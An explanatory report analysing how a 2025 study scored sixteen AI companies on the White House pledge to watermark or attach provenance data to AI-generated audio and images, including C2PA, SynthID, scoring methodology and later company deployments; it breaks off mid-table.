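# How a 2025 study scored AI companies on the White House watermarking and provenance pledge

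## What the companies promised about AI-generated audio and images

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on eight commitments. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images scored highest, at 92.2%. More than half of the points in that score were default points, which the researchers gave when the question did not apply because a company's scored model makes no audio or images.

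The White House obtained the commitments in three rounds. On 21 July 2023, it announced that seven companies had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House announced Apple's commitment on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

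The eight commitments are grouped under safety, security and trust. They include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Commitment 5, the pledge on AI-generated audio and images, is the first under trust.

The commitments were voluntary, and a signatory that did nothing faced no penalty. Within days, the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that they lacked any enforcement mechanism. Wang and colleagues note that the government also did not set up a way to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. The companies stated only that they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but nobody has withdrawn the commitments.

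### The text of the pledge

The pledge is one paragraph in the White House's July 2023 document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Its stated aim is that people should be able to understand when audio or visual content is AI-generated. The rest of the paragraph lists four commitments toward that aim, some stronger than others.

The companies' main promise is to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for the audio and images that their publicly available systems produce. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was made. A watermark is a signal, visible or hidden, placed in the content itself. The "and/or" means that either method is enough. The promise covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermarking system, so a generator already on the market can stay unmarked.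 Since there is no deadline, a company that delays developing the watermark can release more products that the pledge doesn't cover.

Signatories also agreed to develop detection tools or APIs (interfaces through which other software can submit a file) that determine whether a piece of content came from their own system. A tool that recognises only one company's images cannot identify a fake made with a competitor's system. The pledge also does not specify who gets access, so a tool open only to a few selected testers would arguably satisfy it.

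Whichever method a company uses, the mark "should include" something that identifies the company's service or model as the source, so a label saying only that AI made the content would fall short. The mark does not have to identify the user, so the pledge helps viewers trace a fake to the system that made it, but not to the person who requested it.

Finally, signatories promised to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", towards a shared technical framework for telling AI-generated content from content made by people. This commits them to taking part, but not to achieving any particular result. Companies still have a reason to take part, because a viewer who sees an unfamiliar image does not know which of a dozen companies' tools to try.

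### How signed provenance data works

The best-known format for provenance data comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Both the coalition and its technical standard are called C2PA. Users see records in this format under the name Content Credentials.

When an image generator that follows the C2PA standard saves a picture, it records a set of statements, called assertions in the standard's specification, *Content Credentials*. These can cover the program used, the time, and each action performed on the file, and a dedicated field identifies actions performed by an AI system. The software also computes a hash, a short string derived from the picture's data that changes if the data changes at all. Every record must contain both a statement of actions and such a hash (C2PA, 2025). The software then signs the record with a private key, a secret number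 that only the signer holds. A certificate ties the key to the signer, and C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates are accepted. Finally, the software stores the signed record in the file with the picture data.

When someone opens the file, a program that supports the standard recomputes the hash and compares it with the recorded one. It also checks the signature with the matching public key and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. If all three checks pass, the viewer learns who signed the record, what the signer stated about the picture's origin, and that the picture has not changed since it was signed.

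Content Credentials show who signed a statement about a picture and whether that statement is intact. They do not show whether the picture is true, and a signer can attach an accurate record to a misleading image. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the software only reads what the creator or publisher put there. It does not inspect the picture for signs of AI.

The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the pixels, not in them. Uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all strip or break it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A screenshot is a new file that never had the record. IPTC describes the data as removable by design, since many programs have legitimate reasons to discard metadata. Editing can also make the check fail. If a program that does not support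 the standard crops the picture but leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches.

According to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), people can remove a file's C2PA record but "cannot easily fake or alter" it. A valid record is therefore good evidence of the file's origin, but little can be inferred from a missing one. C2PA's "durable" credentials partly solve this problem. A company can keep a copy of the record in an online database and put a hidden watermark in the picture that points to the copy, so the record can be found even after a platform strips it from the file.

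### How a hidden watermark works

SynthID is Google's system for placing and detecting hidden watermarks in AI-generated content. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images, which Google had by then applied to more than ten billion images and video frames.

The system consists of two neural networks. An encoder takes a finished picture and changes its pixels very slightly, and a decoder examines a picture and decides whether those changes are present. Google trains the two together. Write x for an image, f for the encoder, g for the decoder and τ for a randomly chosen everyday edit, such as compression or cropping. Training searches for the f and g that make the average of

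ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

as small as possible, on the condition that d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε. Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The expression on the left penalises watermarked images that the decoder misses, and the one on the right penalises unmarked images that it wrongly flags. The function d measures how different the original and the watermarked copy look to a person, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Raising ε makes the watermark easier to detect after rough handling, at the price of making it easier to see.

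The decoder outputs a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as watermarked. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant offered to partners, at a threshold where one in a thousand unmarked images is wrongly flagged. Using that threshold, a platform would wrongly flag about a thousand of every million unmarked images it checked.

Besides the yes-or-no signal, the watermark can carry a payload, a short string of bits that the decoder reads. The payload can identify which generator made the content, as the pledge's identifier clause requires, even when many generators share one watermarking system. This has become more important since OpenAI adopted SynthID, for images in May 2026 and for audio that July, because a SynthID watermark alone no longer shows that the content came from Google.

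The watermark is in the pixels, so it remains when a platform strips the metadata, and it can survive a screenshot. OpenAI's help page says that changes such as compression, cropping, noise, edits and format conversion can still degrade it, and that an audio clip may be too short for the check to work. Deliberate attacks are a harder problem. An attacker may try to erase the watermark from a fake, or add one to a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues, who built the system, concede that perfect security is impossible and say they focused on making the main attacks difficult and expensive. A watermark also holds less information than Content Credentials, because a few hidden bits cannot store a history of edits. For that reason, OpenAI now puts both in its images.

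### Labels and classifiers

People looking at a picture can't see a signed record or a hidden watermark, but they can see a label, such as a caption, icon or logo. Some platforms create labels from provenance data. TikTok checks uploaded videos for Content Credentials and labels a video as AI-generated if its credentials record that it is, and LinkedIn places a small "cr" pin on images with valid credentials. A company can also add a visible watermark to the picture, though Gowal and colleagues regard visible watermarks as ineffective now that deep learning can remove them. The pledge includes language about enabling users to understand what they see, but it does not require labels, so a signal that only software can read is enough to meet it.

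A classifier is a model trained on examples of real and generated content. It needs no mark, because it uses statistical traces to estimate whether content is real or generated. In 2024 OpenAI released one to a small group of researchers. Sherwood News reported that, by the company's figures, it identified 98.8% of images made with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's own image generator, but did worse on images from rivals such as Midjourney. The 98.8% figure does not measure how often the classifier would flag a real photograph. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and add that even a perfect one usually could not identify the exact source.

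The pledge doesn't specify a detection method, so a company could offer either a classifier or a tool that detects its watermark or signature. A detected watermark or signature is stronger evidence because the company put it there, whereas a classifier's result is an informed guess.

### Hard cases

The pledge covers only "audio or visual content", not AI-written text, though readers of the news in July 2023 could easily have thought otherwise. DW's *AI* (2023), published on the day of the announcement, listed text among the content that companies would watermark, but a few lines later quoted an official who said the measure applied to audio and visual content.

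The pledge also does not cover the default voice of an AI assistant, which is listed in the text as an example of content designed to be readily recognisable as the product of a company's AI. This exception would not apply if the same company's software imitated a real person's voice, because an imitation is meant not to be recognised as artificial.

Another exception covers content that is "readily distinguishable from reality", such as an obvious cartoon. WilmerHale summarised it as an exception for content that is easily recognisable as AI-created, but the actual wording is broader. A watercolour of a fox in a waistcoat is clearly not a photograph, but viewers can't tell by looking whether a painter or a model made it. On a literal reading, the company need not mark the picture, even though the stated aim is to let people know when an image is AI-generated. The text also offers no test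 for harder cases, such as a photorealistic dragon over a real city.

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. A new image generator on a par with DALL-E 2 would therefore have been exempt, even if its fakes were convincing. The list includes no audio generator to compare new voice models against.

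The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the pledge word for word but applies the commitments to models more powerful than the same company's most advanced model so far. This was substantially stricter for a company well behind the leaders, which could have released one model after another under the July wording without any of them being covered. Models that do not beat the company's own best remain exempt.

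The new wording dropped the separate reference to image generation. If a company's most advanced model is a chatbot, it is unclear how to decide whether its new image generator is "overall more powerful". The September document also has no clause on whether the new scope applies to the seven companies that signed in July.

The promise is hardest to judge in a common situation, when a company generates a realistic image with valid Content Credentials, a user posts it, and the platform strips the data. Whether the company has kept its promise depends on what "robust" means, and neither version of the text defines it. If it means hard to forge, signed provenance data easily qualifies. But watermark engineers use the word differently, and Gowal and colleagues call a watermark robust if a decoder can still find it after everyday changes to the image. Provenance data that is lost on upload fails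 that standard, so a company relying on it alone would also need a watermark.

The text does not specify which meaning applies, and it does not require platforms to preserve the data, even when a signatory owns the platform. Microsoft, which signed in July 2023, attaches Content Credentials to its AI-generated content. It also owns LinkedIn. IPTC reports that LinkedIn shows the "cr" pin but removes the underlying data from the image it displays, so a user who saves that image cannot check it.

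## How the study scored the pledge and what it found

None of the eight commitments specifies how much a company has to do to fulfil it. To make them scorable, Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, which follow the wording of the commitments. Each commitment has two to seven indicators, and the watermarking and provenance pledge has four. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, which made 480 scores, each either 0 or 1.

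### How the researchers assigned the scores

The researchers used only what the companies had published, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and stopped collecting on 31 December 2024. They excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company then controls its score by deciding what to publish.

The researchers first collected each company's main documents by hand. They then used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search engine, for anything each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator. They checked the linked documents themselves and reviewed hundreds of documents in all.

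A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers' search found company documents showing that it had done what the indicator asks, and 0 if the search found no sufficient documents. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the pledge does not require companies to publish what they do, so a company could keep a promise in private and still score 0. A company could also score 1 without having done what the indicator asks, because the researchers relied on companies' own descriptions of their systems.

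Two of the four researchers scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each. The researchers describe this as substantial agreement, but if the two scorers had given out points at random, at the final scores' rate of about 53%, they would still have agreed on about 50% of the pairs. The actual rate is roughly halfway between that and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

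The researchers wrote the detailed criteria for each indicator during the scoring, as disagreements came up. This probably made the final scores more consistent, but it also means they had already seen much of the evidence when they decided what would count. Where the commitments were vague, they gave points for constructive steps that met a "minimum viable standard", even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

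### The four indicators for the pledge

An appendix to the study sets out what a company had to show for each point:

| Indicator | What earned the point |
|---|---|
| Marking audio | The company develops and implements provenance or watermarking systems for audio from any of its public AI models |
| Marking visual content | The same, for visual content |
| Detection | The company develops tools to verify whether a piece of content was made with its tools |
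| Shared standards | The company works with others towards a standard technical framework for authenticating content |

The titles of the first two indicators include the word "robust" from the pledge, but their criteria leave it out. A company therefore earns the same point for provenance data that disappears when someone uploads the file as for a watermark that survives a screenshot.

The word "any" also means different things in the pledge and the scoring criteria. Companies promised to mark content from "any" of their systems within the pledge's scope, which in a promise normally means all of them. In the criteria, "any" can mean at least one, so a company with five image generators could mark the output of one and receive the point.

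None of the four criteria requires the identifier that a mark should include under the pledge, so a label that only says "made with AI" could count. The detection criterion does not cover who can use the tool or how accurate it is.

The criteria are stricter than the pledge in two respects. They require a company to implement its system, whereas the pledge only commits it to developing one. Apple had announced that it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, but it received no point because the researchers found no evidence that it had done so. The criteria also omit the pledge's exemption for less powerful models, so a company could lose a point over a generator that the pledge does not cover.

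### How the pledge compared with the other commitments

The pledge had the highest average score of the eight commitments. The table lists the averages in order, with the number of points behind each one. The points were calculated from the study's published tables and percentages.

| Commitment | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images (the pledge) | 59 of 64 | 92% |
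| Public reporting on models | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 of 48 | 23% |

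Fourteen of the 16 companies scored 100% on the pledge. Stability AI scored 75%, because the researchers found no evidence that it marked audio, and Apple scored 0%.

An earlier review gives some independent support for the high ranking. In July 2024, for an article in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found more evidence of progress on technical measures such as watermarking and red-teaming than on information sharing and public reporting. Heikkilä also relied largely on what the companies reported about themselves.

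The ranking partly reflects how demanding the criteria were. To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to show that its tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security. No company earned the point for public understanding of AI, which required a sustained programme that taught people about the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. The criteria for the watermarking and provenance pledge did not require comparable coverage. If they had required marks on the output of every public image generator, with an identifier in each mark, some of the 14 perfect scores would probably have been lower.

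### How many of the points were default points

Eight companies received all four of the pledge's points by default because their scored models make no audio or images. They are Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Amazon received one default point, for audio. Default points therefore account for 33 out of 59, or 56%.

Companies earned the other 26 points for something they had done. Since 33 of the 64 scores were default points, only 31 depended on evidence, and 26 of 31 is 83.9%. Wang and colleagues give this figure for the eight companies that make audio or visual models. It matches their tables only if Amazon's default point is left out, because including it would give the eight companies 27 of 32, or 84.4%.

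The pledge's average depends on how one treats the default points:

| Treatment of the 33 default points | Points | Average | Rank among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as points, as the study did | 59 of 64 | 92.2% | First |
| Leave them out as not applicable | 26 of 31 | 83.9% | First |
| Count them as zeros | 26 of 64 | 40.6% | Fourth |

The last row is a lower bound. Scoring this way would be unreasonable because it would penalise Anthropic for not marking images that its models cannot make. Even at this lower bound, the pledge would rank above red-teaming and the three commitments below it.

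The 83.9% average covers only eight of the 16 signatories, including most of the larger companies, while the other commitments' averages cover all 16. That difference could make the pledge look better by comparison, but it has little effect, since none of the other seven commitments averages as much as 70% among the same eight companies.

However, 83.9% does not describe a typical company well. Four of the five missed points were Apple's, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had had at least 15 months. The other seven companies earned 26 of 27 points, or 96.3%. The indicators therefore separate Apple from the rest but are almost no help in judging which of the other companies marks its content best.

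### Whether a default point should count as a point

The main argument for default points is that a company whose systems make no audio or images has nothing to mark, so it cannot break the pledge. Default points also mean that every company is scored out of 30, which makes the totals easy to compare.

Awarding points by default makes comparisons between companies misleading. Stability AI, which makes an image generator, earned three of the pledge's four points with evidence and scored 75%. Scale AI received all four by default and scored 100%. Overall, both companies finished with 11 points out of 30, or 36.7%. If the researchers had marked Scale AI's four indicators as not applicable, it would have had 7 points out of 26, or 26.9%, well below Stability AI.

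Default points also conflict with the study's definition of a score of 1, which requires public documents showing that the company did what the indicator asks. The score tables list no source for these points, only an explanation that the company's models do not make such content.

The argument that an indicator does not apply to some companies is also weaker for the indicator on shared standards, because a company does not need an image generator to help write a standard for identifying AI-generated images. The pledge says that companies will do this "as appropriate", which gives a company without such products a reasonable excuse for not taking part but does not mean that it took part. Eight of the 33 default points were for this indicator.

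A point given by default is only as reliable as the judgement that the company makes no relevant content. The researchers usually based that judgement on one flagship model per company, and they acknowledge that the commitments may also cover other models.

"Not applicable" would have been a better score, because it neither penalises a company for lacking a product nor credits it with marking anything. The researchers were open about the problem. They discuss the result under a heading that attributes the high scores to non-applicability, and they print the 83.9% beside the 92.2%. But a reader who sees only the chart of scores will find Cohere and Google both at 100%, with nothing to show that Cohere's score required no action.

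The pledge's 33 default points raise the study's overall result modestly. The average across all indicators and companies is 53.3%, or 256 of 480 points. Without the default points, it would be 49.9%, or 223 of 447. Companies with low totals benefit most. Leaving out Anthropic's four default points would lower its score only from 80% to 76.9%, while Scale AI's score would drop by almost ten percentage points without its default points.

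### Differences between the versions of the study

The researchers posted a preprint on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. The final paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society on 15 October. The pledge's two averages, 92.2% and 83.9%, are the same in both versions of the preprint and in the published paper. The only related change is that the published paper corrects the number of companies in the 83.9% average from seven to eight, which matches the tables.

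The average for protecting model weights did rise, from 16.7% to 22.9% (from 8 to 11 points out of 48), entirely because of Palantir. The preprint's appendix gives Palantir default points on all three model-weight indicators because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. But the preprint's chart shows Palantir at 0% on that commitment, and the preprint's 16.7% average leaves out the three points.

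The published paper includes them in the new average but not everywhere else. Its abstract still gives 17%, and its results section still reports that 11 companies scored 0% and none received full marks. Palantir's total is still 36.7%, or 11 points, although the preprint's table for the company shows 14. Seven of those 14 are default points, four for the pledge and three for model weights. Protecting model weights ranks last with either average, so the order of the commitments does not change.

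### What the researchers recommended

The study ends with three recommendations for governments that negotiate such commitments, and the scoring of the pledge illustrates all of them.

Wang and colleagues first recommend that commitments be precise, stating a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. The pledge doesn't describe such evidence. Because it doesn't define "robust", the researchers had to choose their own standard, and they chose one that nearly every company with a relevant product could meet. They recognise that voluntary commitments are useful partly because they are flexible, and suggest putting the technical details in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

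The second recommendation is to target commitments at particular companies or at a particular role in the AI supply chain. The default points exist largely because the White House gave the same text to 16 companies with very different businesses. There would have been little need for them if it had asked only companies that offer audio or image generators to sign the pledge. The researchers point to a later set of White House commitments, agreed in 2024 on image-based sexual abuse, as a better model. Those commitments give Meta and Microsoft different duties that reflect the platforms each company runs.

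Third, the researchers want the public to be able to verify what companies have done. They suggest, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing that lists its actions under each commitment. They praise an Anthropic web page that matches the company's commitments to its actions, but add that such a page does not prove the company meets their standard. For the pledge, a useful report would list every public product that makes audio or images and how the company marks its output. It could also separate new measures from those a company had already planned. The scores cannot do this, because a company that had decided to watermark its images before July 2023 received the same point as one that started in response to the pledge.

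## What the companies had deployed to earn their points

Of the pledge's 64 scores, 31 depended on evidence. These scores belong to the eight signatories that make audio or images: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues' short justifications for each score show that a company could earn a point for watermarking everything a model produces, offering creators an optional tool, publishing a research method, or stating that it was working on something.

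| Company | Audio | Images and video | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Web app in which creators can sign audio files | The same app; the Firefly image generator also supports Content Credentials | Public tool that reads Content Credentials |
| Amazon | Default point | Watermark on every image and video from Nova | Interface for images from an older model, with a Nova update on the way |
| Google | SynthID | SynthID | SynthID |
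| Meta | AudioSeal, a research method | Visible marks on photorealistic images | Statement that Meta was building tools |
| Microsoft | Watermark on speech from one feature | Provenance data from its AI services | Public tool that reads Content Credentials |
| OpenAI | Watermark, according to the study | Watermark, according to the study | Classifier for DALL-E 3 images |
| Stability AI | No evidence (0) | Content Credentials on images from its API | The same Content Credentials |
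| Apple | No evidence (0) | Stated intention only (0) | No evidence (0) |

### Marks on audio and images

Amazon had the strongest evidence. It stated that every image or video from Nova, its family of generative models, has a watermark. The watermark is added automatically, so someone who wants to pass off a Nova image as a photograph has to remove it.

Adobe earned its point for audio with a web app that lets creators attach Content Credentials to batches of images, audio and video. This is useful to a musician who wants credit for a recording, but someone making a fake would not use it. The app also signs work made without AI. The justification does not mention an Adobe model that generates audio, and if there was none, Adobe should have received this point by default, as Amazon did. Adobe's point for images is better justified because its image generator, Firefly, supports Content Credentials.

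For audio, Meta received the point for AudioSeal, a watermarking technique that lets a detector locate the AI-generated parts of a speech recording. The justification doesn't list any product that used it. Since the criterion requires a company to implement its system for a public model, a published method should not have been enough. For images, Meta had put visible marks on photorealistic AI-generated images. It left out other styles, which is consistent with the pledge's exception for content that is readily distinguishable from reality.

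Microsoft watermarked speech made with "personal voice", a feature that copies a particular person's voice. This is only one feature, but the pledge most needs to cover audio like this because listeners could mistake it for the real person.

Google earned both of its marking points for SynthID, but the justifications do not list the products that used it. At least one generative editing tool, Reimagine in Google Photos, did not yet use it at the study's cut-off. According to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025), Google Photos began adding the watermark to pictures edited with Reimagine in February 2025, about five weeks after the cut-off.

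The study credits OpenAI with "tamper-resistant watermarking" on its audiovisual content, which probably overstates what the company had done for images. In 2024 its images had C2PA provenance data but not yet a SynthID watermark. The point is still justified because the pledge accepts either provenance data or a watermark.

Stability AI had built Content Credentials into its API. But it also publishes the weights of its image models, so people can run them on their own computers, and images made that way don't get credentials from the API. The measure that earned the company its point therefore covers only some of the images made with its models.

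### Detection tools

Seven companies earned the point for detection, but they had very different things to offer someone holding a suspicious file.

Adobe had developed a public tool, Verify, that shows whether a known source issued a file's Content Credentials. Microsoft earned its point for what appears to be the same tool, which the study describes as a way to inspect images made with OpenAI's DALL-E through Microsoft's cloud service. Verify can't check a file's credentials once a platform has stripped them.

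Stability AI had no detection tool of its own. The researchers gave it the detection point for integrating Content Credentials, which had also earned it the point for marking images. They may have reasoned that existing tools could read the credentials. That would be enough for a viewer, but the criterion is whether the company develops such a tool.

Amazon had an interface that detected the watermark of its older Titan Image Generator, and the company said an update for Nova was rolling out. OpenAI had a DALL-E 3 classifier, which did not work on audio and was not open to the public. The detection indicator covers audio and images together, so an image-only tool earned the full point.

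Meta's evidence was a statement that it was building tools to identify markers "at scale" under the C2PA and IPTC standards. The study calls these markers "visible", which is probably a mistake, because both standards concern data inside the file that viewers don't see.

The criteria require a company to implement a marking system but only to develop a detection tool. Meta therefore earned a point for a detection tool still in development, while Apple earned none for its plan to label images.

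Meta's point for audio and Stability AI's point for detection are the hardest to reconcile with the criteria. Without them, the companies would have earned 24 of the 31 points that depended on evidence, or 77.4% instead of 83.9%. The pledge would still rank first among the eight commitments.

### Membership of C2PA

Six of the eight companies sat on C2PA's steering committee: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Apple and Stability AI were not affiliated with it.

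The researchers did not require membership in C2PA for the point on shared standards. They cite C2PA for Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but for Adobe they cite the Content Authenticity Initiative, a separate coalition that Adobe formed, which had more than 1,500 members. Google and Meta received the point for working with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, on practices for AI-generated media. Stability AI received it for working with the Content Authenticity Initiative and adopting C2PA's format.

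A seat on the committee is easy to verify, but a company can hold one without using the format in its products. Amazon earned its point for marking images with its own watermark, not with Content Credentials. Stability AI had no seat but used the format.

### Which products the researchers scored

The researchers said they scored each company's flagship model when an indicator concerned a particular model, partly because the September 2023 version of the commitments refers to each company's most advanced model. They did not apply this rule consistently to the watermarking and provenance pledge.

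The researchers list o1, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 as the flagships for OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. All three models produce text, so under the rule the companies should have received default points, like Cohere. The researchers instead scored them on other products, such as DALL-E 3 and Microsoft's voice feature. This makes sense because the pledge covers "any" publicly available system within its scope, and ignoring DALL-E 3 would be odd when judging whether OpenAI marks its images.

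Apple's listed flagship is also a family of language models. Under a strict flagship rule, Apple would have received four default points instead of four zeros, and its total would have risen from 13.3% to 26.7%, still the lowest of the 16 companies.

The audio scores were also inconsistent. Amazon received a default point because its flagship, Nova, did not produce audio, but Stability AI scored 0 even though its flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, makes only images. Both companies sold separate audio generators. Stability AI had Stable Audio, which makes music and sound effects, and Amazon had Polly, which turns text into speech. If Stability AI scored 0 because of Stable Audio, the researchers should have asked whether Amazon marked speech from Polly.

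If the researchers had applied the flagship rule strictly, all 16 companies would have scored 100% on the pledge. At least 51 of the 64 points would have been default points, and readers would have learned almost nothing from the scores. Looking at other products was therefore better, but the researchers would have needed to do it for every company.

For most of the companies with default points, the scoring does not appear to have covered models other than the flagship. Anthropic's justification is that the company "does not produce audiovisual models", which covers everything it makes. The justification for the other seven is only that their flagship models do not generate audio or images.

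This matters most for Nvidia, whose listed flagship, Nemotron-4 340B, produces text. In 2024 Nvidia also offered Edify, a set of models for generating images and 3D objects, which Getty Images and Shutterstock used in their commercial generators. One could argue that those two companies, not Nvidia, ran the systems the public used and were responsible for marking the output, but a default point based on Nemotron doesn't establish that.

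Nvidia might have earned its point for shared standards with evidence. In its section on information sharing, the study mentions that the company was working with DARPA, the US military's research agency, to identify AI-generated images. The researchers did not consider this work for the shared standards indicator because Nvidia already had the point by default.

### What Apple has done since the study

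In June 2024, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company would "mark up the metadata" of pictures from its image generator, Image Playground, according to iMore's *Apple to follow TikTok lead on AI-generated content*.

Apple had begun to label some edited images in iOS 18, its 2024 iPhone software. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18 marks up AI edits with "Apple Photos Clean Up" label* describes how the software wrote "Apple Photos Clean Up" into a photo's metadata when someone used Clean Up, a tool that removes unwanted objects. Recipients had to save the picture to the Photos app and open its details to see the label. The researchers excluded journalism, so this article could not have earned Apple a point. Apple's zero for images may therefore partly reflect what it had published as well as what it had done.

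Apple also had less to mark in 2024 than its competitors, because Image Playground did not yet make photorealistic pictures. The pledge probably exempted some of Apple's output for that reason.

That changed on 8 June 2026, when Apple (2026) announced a version of Image Playground that could make photorealistic images and said that its pictures would automatically include a hidden SynthID watermark. Photos edited with Apple's AI tools would also get one.

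Apple released iOS 27 in September, when Gizmodo still described SynthID support as upcoming. Chawake (2026) reported on 27 October, in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone*, that the watermark arrived with iOS 27.2. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27.2 just upgraded Apple Photos in two ways, here's what's new*, dates the release to that week. If Apple launched the photorealistic generator with iOS 27, as planned, people could make photorealistic images without the watermark for about a month.

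IT之家's *肉眼不可见* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Apple's support page lists the tools that add the watermark: Image Playground, Image Wand (which turns sketches into pictures) and three editing tools in Photos called Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing. Editing a real photograph with any of those three also adds the watermark. Anyone can check an image for it by uploading the image to synthid.com.

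Under the study's criteria, Apple would now earn the point for marking images. It would probably also earn the detection point if the researchers treated it as they treated Stability AI, although Google developed the detector. None of these changes involves audio.

Apple has also started working on the opposite problem, proving that a photograph is real. The iPhone 18 Pro's camera marks image data as it takes a picture, and Apple's servers turn that data into a reference image that the company describes as unalterable. Gizmodo reports that Apple likens it to a digital negative. A viewer can compare the reference image with an edited copy.

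### Changes at the other companies

The largest change since 2024 is that people outside the companies can use more of the detection tools. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced in November 2025 that anyone could upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Until then, Google had been testing its dedicated detection portal with journalists and media professionals. By March 2026, the app also checked video and audio, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Users must sign in. The app checks for Content Credentials as well as SynthID, so it can also give information about files from other companies.

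In May 2026, OpenAI released a preview of a public verification tool that checks uploaded images for Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks originating from OpenAI. This is a substantial improvement on the 2024 classifier, because anyone can use it and it looks for marks that the company added. At launch, the tool covered only images from OpenAI's own products, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* noted, but the pledge requires no more than that.

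Some of OpenAI's output may still lack one or both marks. According to the company's August 2026 help page, coverage can vary by product, model, file type, export method, and creation date. OpenAI says images have a visible mark only if the user requests one.

In August 2026, Adobe began automatically attaching C2PA data to content that people generate or edit with AI in supported parts of its enterprise marketing software. Its 2024 web app did not provide this kind of default marking. Customers cannot turn the marking off, according to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*. Visible watermarks remain optional.

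Amazon's default point for audio would no longer be justified, because in April 2025 the company released Nova Sonic, a model that generates speech. A new assessment would have to look for evidence that Amazon marks that speech.

### Companies that received default points

At least two of the eight companies that received all their points by default now generate images or video under their own names, and both have started marking the output.

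According to PhotoWorkout's *Anthropic Now Watermarks Claude's Text and Signs Its Images*, Anthropic confirmed on 11 August 2026 that Claude models released on or after 2 August attach signed Content Credentials to the images they generate. This applies worldwide, and anyone can check the images with free C2PA tools. Anthropic also puts a hidden watermark in Claude's text, which the pledge does not require, but it had not released a public detector for it at the time of the announcement.

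In January 2025, days after the study's cut-off, Nvidia released Cosmos, a family of models that generate video. Later that year, Nvidia began adding SynthID watermarks to videos from a preview version it hosted online. Cosmos is mainly for training robots and self-driving cars, so its videos are less likely than most to deceive the public. Even so, Nvidia could now earn a point for marking visual content with evidence.

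## Whether people can recognise the marked content

The pledge's stated purpose is to let people understand when audio or visual content is AI-generated. Wang and colleagues relied only on what companies had published, so their scores do not measure whether people can recognise this content.

For a viewer to recognise a generated picture, the generator has to mark it, and the mark has to survive any editing and the upload to a platform. The platform or a detection tool must then read the mark and show the result, and the viewer must notice and understand it. The signatories promised marks and detection tools, but not that platforms would show labels or that viewers would understand them. A failure at those later steps therefore does not break the pledge, even though it defeats the pledge's purpose.

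### Whether generators mark their output

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They chose them from Google results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They made at least two images with each generator, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and hidden watermarks they had detectors for, and read each provider's documentation.

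Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) used a machine-readable mark, and five of those 19 marked only some of their images. Five of the 50 were signatories' own tools, and all five used a mark:

| Tool | Signatory | Machine-readable mark | Visible mark |
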